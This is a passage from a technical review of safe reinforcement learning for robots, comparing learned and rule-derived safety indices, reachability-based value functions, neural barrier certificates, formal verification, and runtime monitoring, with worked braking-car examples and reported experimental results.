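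The researchers also counted how often each policy violated the condition on φ, whether or not the robot touched an obstacle. FAC-SIS reached what they call "nearly stable zero" violations, as did a policy trained with an index already known to be valid. Policies trained with the handcrafted and distance-only indices kept violating the condition even after they had converged. This is good evidence that the learned index and policy worked together in the states the robot visited.

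### Failures that were not collisions

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues built a simpler environment in which a point robot had to pass a circular hazard to reach a goal. They simulated 100 trajectories for each index. A trajectory counted as a success only if the robot stayed out of the hazard and never reached a state where no action met the condition on φ.

| Index | σ | n | k | Success | No permitted action | Entered hazard |
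|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Handcrafted | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Before learning | not given | not given | not given | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Learned | 0.096 | 1.149 | 0.782 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Derived by rule | 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rise from 85% to 99% is in the share of trajectories on which the certificate always had a permitted action. Collisions did not fall, because the robot never entered the hazard with either index. With the handcrafted index, the robot had no permitted action at some point on 30 trajectories, but it still avoided the hazard on all of them.

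The handcrafted and rule-derived indices differ only in the safety margin σ, and the one with the larger σ did worse. A larger σ raises φ everywhere, so φ is above zero in more states. The policy must find an action that lowers φ in each of those states, so a larger margin can make the certificate invalid.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the one remaining failure occurred because the states in this environment differed from those in training. They also searched a fine grid of states and actions for states with no permitted action, and compared these with the states the robot visited from three sets of starting positions. The overlap was very small but not zero.

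### Comparison with the largest safe set

This system is small enough for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate numerically which states a perfect controller could keep safe. Ma and colleagues compared this set with the region where φ is zero or less, in three slices of the state space with different headings. The handcrafted index marked some inevitably unsafe states as safe, but the learned index's region lay entirely inside the true safe set in all three slices.

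This is a stronger check than counting collisions, because it covers states that the robot may never have visited. But it does not prove that the index is valid. The braking car with k = 2 would pass the same test if its speed never exceeded 20 m/s, since it could stop in time from every state with φ ≤ 0. Yet between 10 and 20 m/s, φ could rise above zero even under full braking.

Ma and colleagues say that the learned index is feasible only in the region that reinforcement learning samples, while the rule-derived index is feasible across the whole state space. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarantees that a rule-derived index leaves a safe action in every state for collision avoidance in two dimensions. The learned index's narrower coverage may have helped performance. The robot's average tracking error was 3.38 with the learned index and 3.46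 with the rule-derived one, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the learned index being less conservative.

*Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) proves that, with dense enough sampling, a learned index has a permitted action at every state in a chosen region, including the states between samples. FAC-SIS takes its samples from the states its policy visits, so fewer of them come from dangerous states as the policy learns to be safe.

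## Later neural certificates and what it takes to prove one

FAC-SIS learns just three numbers, so its index can describe only the safe regions its formula allows. Chen co-authored three later papers in which a neural network learns a function of the state instead.

### Learning the worst violation ahead

In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the worst violation on the way from each state. Under a policy π, they define the safety value

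V(s) = max over all t ≥ 0 of h(s_t), starting from s₀ = s.

If V(s) is zero or negative, a system starting from s stays safe forever. The algorithm trains the policy to maximize reward under the constraint V(s) ≤ 0, using a multiplier network like the one in FAC-SIS. It can learn V from single steps because V(s) = max{h(s), V(s')}.

For the braking car, this gives the right answer without a hand-built formula. A car that starts 12 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes fully stops 3 m inside the forbidden zone, so V = 3. The function g = 5 + v²/10 − d, which includes the stopping distance, has the same value, and the two agree at every distance and speed as long as the car is driving toward the obstacle.

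To make the learning converge, Yu and colleagues add a discount γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s')}.

Discounting gives the current state some weight even when the worst is still to come, so a state that leads to a crash can look safe. In the simulation with 0.1 s steps, the car that cannot avoid crashing has a value of 2.8 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9 its value is −1.6, which would mark it as safe.

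Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, but only when there are finitely many states and actions, and they concede that the conditions "may be strict and ideal". On a system with two state variables, the learned region closely matched a numerical solution for the largest safe one. They also trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle while staying within a band of heights. The final policy had no violations and tracked the circle accurately wherever the band allowed. A policy trained with a hand-designed barrier function also had no violations, but it only flew horizontally. The reachability method broke the constraint more often early in training because it explores the edge of the safe region.

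### A barrier network trained on recorded transitions

In *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023), Yang, Jiang and colleagues learned a barrier function directly by training a network B(s) on transitions, the pairs of successive states recorded while the policy runs. A barrier certificate must be positive at unsafe states and zero or negative in the region where the system should stay. It must also satisfy an invariance condition, such as B(s') ≤ (1 − α) B(s), where s' is the state after s. The training loss measures how much the network violates such conditions in the data, so the method needs no model of the dynamics.

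Under the invariance condition, if B is positive at one state, it must also have been positive at the state before, so a positive value in the forbidden zone implies positive values at all earlier states on the trajectory. In the simulation, the doomed car enters the forbidden zone on the ninth step. A loss that compares only neighbouring states has to propagate the positive sign back through nine estimates, and an error in any of them can stop it.

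Yang and colleagues therefore extended the condition to several steps. Over n steps it has the same form as the GCBF condition,

B(s_{t+n}) ≤ (1 − α)ⁿ B(s_t),

and with n = 9 this links the doomed state directly to the violation. Longer comparisons have a cost, because they depend on more of the policy's random actions and so vary more from one recording to the next. The multi-step loss balances this variance against the bias of short comparisons. An older version of the policy made the recordings, so the policy update also weights them by how likely the new policy is to act the same way.

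The tests covered classic control problems, robots in Safety Gym and the MetaDrive driving simulator. Yang and colleagues report "near-zero" violations, a weaker result than the zero violations for FAC-SIS, although the tasks differed.

### Growing the region before learning the barrier

Many methods learn a barrier function from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and the labels can be wrong. A label based on distance marks the car at 12 m as safe, even though it can no longer avoid a crash. Labels from expert demonstrations leave out many safe states because a cautious expert never visits them. In *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues compute the labels instead.

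They use a "constraint decay function",

F(s) = γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is 1 at a state that already violates the constraint and 0 at a state from which no violation ever follows. For the doomed car, N = 9, so with γ = 0.9 the value is 0.39. Unlike the discounted safety value, F is positive for any future crash, however distant.

The algorithm alternates between learning F for the current policy, which identifies the region where that policy stays safe, and changing the policy to lower F, which expands the region. Suppose the current policy always brakes at half strength. In the simulation it needs 20.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a state with only 19.8 m available is outside its region. One time step of full braking leaves the car at 9.5 m/s with 18.8 m available, and half-strength braking from there takes 18.5 m. Full braking at the original state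 therefore lowers F to zero, and the state joins the region. With exact calculations, the region keeps growing until it reaches the limit for full braking, which is 10.5 m at this speed. The final region then supplies the labels for the barrier function.

The best achievable F satisfies

F*(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ min_a F*(s'),

where c(s) is 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, and the minimum is over the available actions. If a program starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, the largest error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time. The exact solution is zero precisely on the largest region that any policy can keep safe. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a related method developed without Chen, comes with a guarantee that its region never shrinks from one round to the next.

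A network only approximates F, however, and small errors matter most at the edge of the region, where F is exactly zero. With γ = 0.9, a crash 44 steps away gives F a value of about 0.01. If the network is accurate only to 0.01, its output cannot distinguish that state from a safe one. With γ = 0.99, F does not fall to that value until the crash is 459 steps away, but the error shrinks much more slowly. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues again found near-zero violations, with rewards comparable to or higher than those of the other methods.

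### What a low loss leaves open

A certificate loss of zero over every state would prove safety. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) points out that training minimizes the loss only over samples, which may not bring the true loss to zero. The braking car's index with k = 2 had no violations in data below 10 m/s but was invalid at higher speeds.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) shows that data from inside a region can improve a model outside it only if the dynamics are continuous in some sense, so that similar states and actions have similar results. The paper's method starts from a rough model that is known to contain the true one. It explores only where every outcome the model allows is safe, then uses the new data to narrow the model and enlarge the region it can explore. This region can stop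 growing before it reaches the largest truly safe region, because the states beyond it are too uncertain to explore.

A short continuity argument in *Data-Driven Safe Policy Optimization for Black-Box Dynamical Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) can also cover the states between samples. If a certificate's condition holds with a margin of at least m at every sample, and its value changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the condition holds at every state within m/L of a sample.

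If m = 0.1 and L = 2, every state must lie within 0.05 of a sample. If each state variable ranges from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any one variable, ten samples per variable are enough. Two variables then need 100 samples, and six need a million. The intersection task in the GCBF paper, with 41 variables, would need 10⁴¹. The bound L also has to be correct between the samples, which is hard to establish when the dynamics are unknown.

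Zhang and colleagues describe their learned barrier function as provably safe, but their algorithm replaces the strict conditions the proof requires with penalties in a training loss. A trained network can have a small penalty and still violate those conditions, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. They report a safety rate of over 95%, so a few episodes in a hundred may still have ended in a collision.

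They also criticize the 2023 barrier network for lacking provable safety, and they tested the reachability method as one of five baselines. A simulated robot had to visit three areas in a fixed order without hitting any of eight obstacles. After 20,000 training episodes, each baseline either failed the task or broke the safety constraint, though all five did reasonably well on an easier version with one obstacle and two areas. The test is useful because outside researchers ran it, but they were comparing the baselines with their own method, which they had built for tasks with an ordered list of goals.

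### Deriving a valid index from known limits

Sampling is unnecessary if algebra can show that a suitable action always exists. For the braking car, the safety index is

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n + k v.

Under full braking at rate b, φ changes at the rate n d^(n−1) v − k b. The car needs this to be zero or negative only where φ ≥ 0, and at those states d^n is at most σ + d_min^n + k v. For n ≥ 1 and speeds up to v_max, it is therefore enough that

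n (σ + d_min^n + k v_max)^((n−1)/n) · v_max ≤ k b.

With n = 1, this reduces to k ≥ v_max/b, which gives the earlier k = 6 for speeds up to 30 m/s without sampling. When n is greater than 1, a larger σ makes the inequality harder to satisfy, which is consistent with the failures of the handcrafted index in the joint-synthesis paper's point-robot test.

*Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) builds the implicit safe set algorithm around a rule-derived index. The index that scored 100% in that test comes from this paper. The algorithm works as a filter and needs no equations of motion, but it must be able to query a simulator for the effect of each possible action. Zhao and colleagues prove that the system then stays in the safe set, or reaches it in finite time if it starts outside. The 2025 journal version, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm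 for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as provable safety throughout training, which FAC-SIS does not offer.

In Safety Gym, the filtered policies had no violations and earned about 95% of the reward of leading safe-learning methods. But the proof depends on an accurate simulator and on correct values for the speed and acceleration limits used to derive the index. The rule applies to collision avoidance, so other kinds of constraints need a new derivation.

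In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in February 2025), Chen and his co-authors used the same index without the simulator or the filter. They trained the policy largely as FAC-SIS does, but with the index fixed. They prove zero violations only for a policy that starts in the safe set and meets the condition everywhere. The converged policies had no violations in Safety Gym or in simulated driving tasks that ran on a real vehicle controller.

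A derivation like this needs a formula simple enough to analyse. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes finding a valid barrier function under limited control inputs as the main challenge, and using one as easier.

### Checking the trained network

The other route is to train a network to represent the certificate, then check it over a whole region with a second program, a verifier. The verifier either proves that the conditions hold everywhere in the region or returns a counterexample, a state where they fail. The learner adds the counterexample to its data and trains again.

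A verifier checking the car's index with k = 2 over speeds from 0 to 30 m/s would reject it and return 30 m/s as the worst case, where φ rises by 2 per step even under full braking. Once the learner raises k to 6, the index passes. That single calculation covers all speeds in the range, including those the car never drove at during training.

A neural network has no such simple formula, so the verifier needs bounds on the network's output. *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* (2023) turns the search for the worst counterexample into an optimization problem over polynomials. The final check is a linear matrix inequality, which computers can solve efficiently, and passing it proves the certificate valid.

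In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) also train the controller, a neural network, first by reinforcement learning for good performance. Their algorithm then alternates between improving the controller and verifying a neural barrier certificate for it, until the controller is formally proven safe. Their published code, *NBCRL*, relies on polynomial inclusion, which replaces the controller network with a polynomial and a bound on the difference between the two.

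Unlike a valid index, such a certificate also shows that this particular controller takes the safe actions. But verifying it requires equations of motion, or reliable bounds on them, for the whole region, and the model-free methods Chen co-authored were designed for systems where neither is available.

### Using a certificate without a proof

According to *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), leading safe learning methods typically offer only empirical evidence of safety, and any proofs they do offer hold only in the limit or under assumptions that fail in practice.

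In a footnote to *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Tengyu Ma (not Haitong Ma) say that end-to-end formal guarantees are not their goal and might be extremely challenging, because the training problem is nonconvex and it is hard to know how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. They aimed for zero violations in practice, including during training. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics and a barrier certificate, collects new data only inside the certified region, and uses the data to improve the model and enlarge the region.

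It had no training violations on tasks with two to four state variables. Its safety depends on the learned model's error estimates being right, and some of these systems are small enough for numerical methods to compute the largest safe set directly. Even so, an unproved certificate that keeps a robot from crashing while it learns is useful. FAC-SIS did not achieve this, though its tasks were much larger.

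An unproved certificate can also be checked while the system runs. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for systems with random disturbances. Their certificate B is at least 1 at unsafe states, and its expected value should never rise from one step to the next. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and at each step it multiplies the score by

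1 + λ (B(s') − B(s)),

where λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly it reacts. If the certificate's condition is true, the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 during a run is then at most 5%, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 at every step. With λ = 5, the score grows by a factor of 1.25 per step and sets off the alarm after 14 steps, when B is 0.8. With λ = 2, the alarm would take 32 steps, but B would reach 1 after only 18. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust λ to the data during the run.

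They tested the monitor on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements, with a preset intervention after each alarm. The combination reduced the number of unsafe runs, and monitoring took 0.43 ms per step. The 5% bound applies to false alarms, not missed failures, so a sudden failure can still reach an unsafe state before the score grows enough to raise an alarm.
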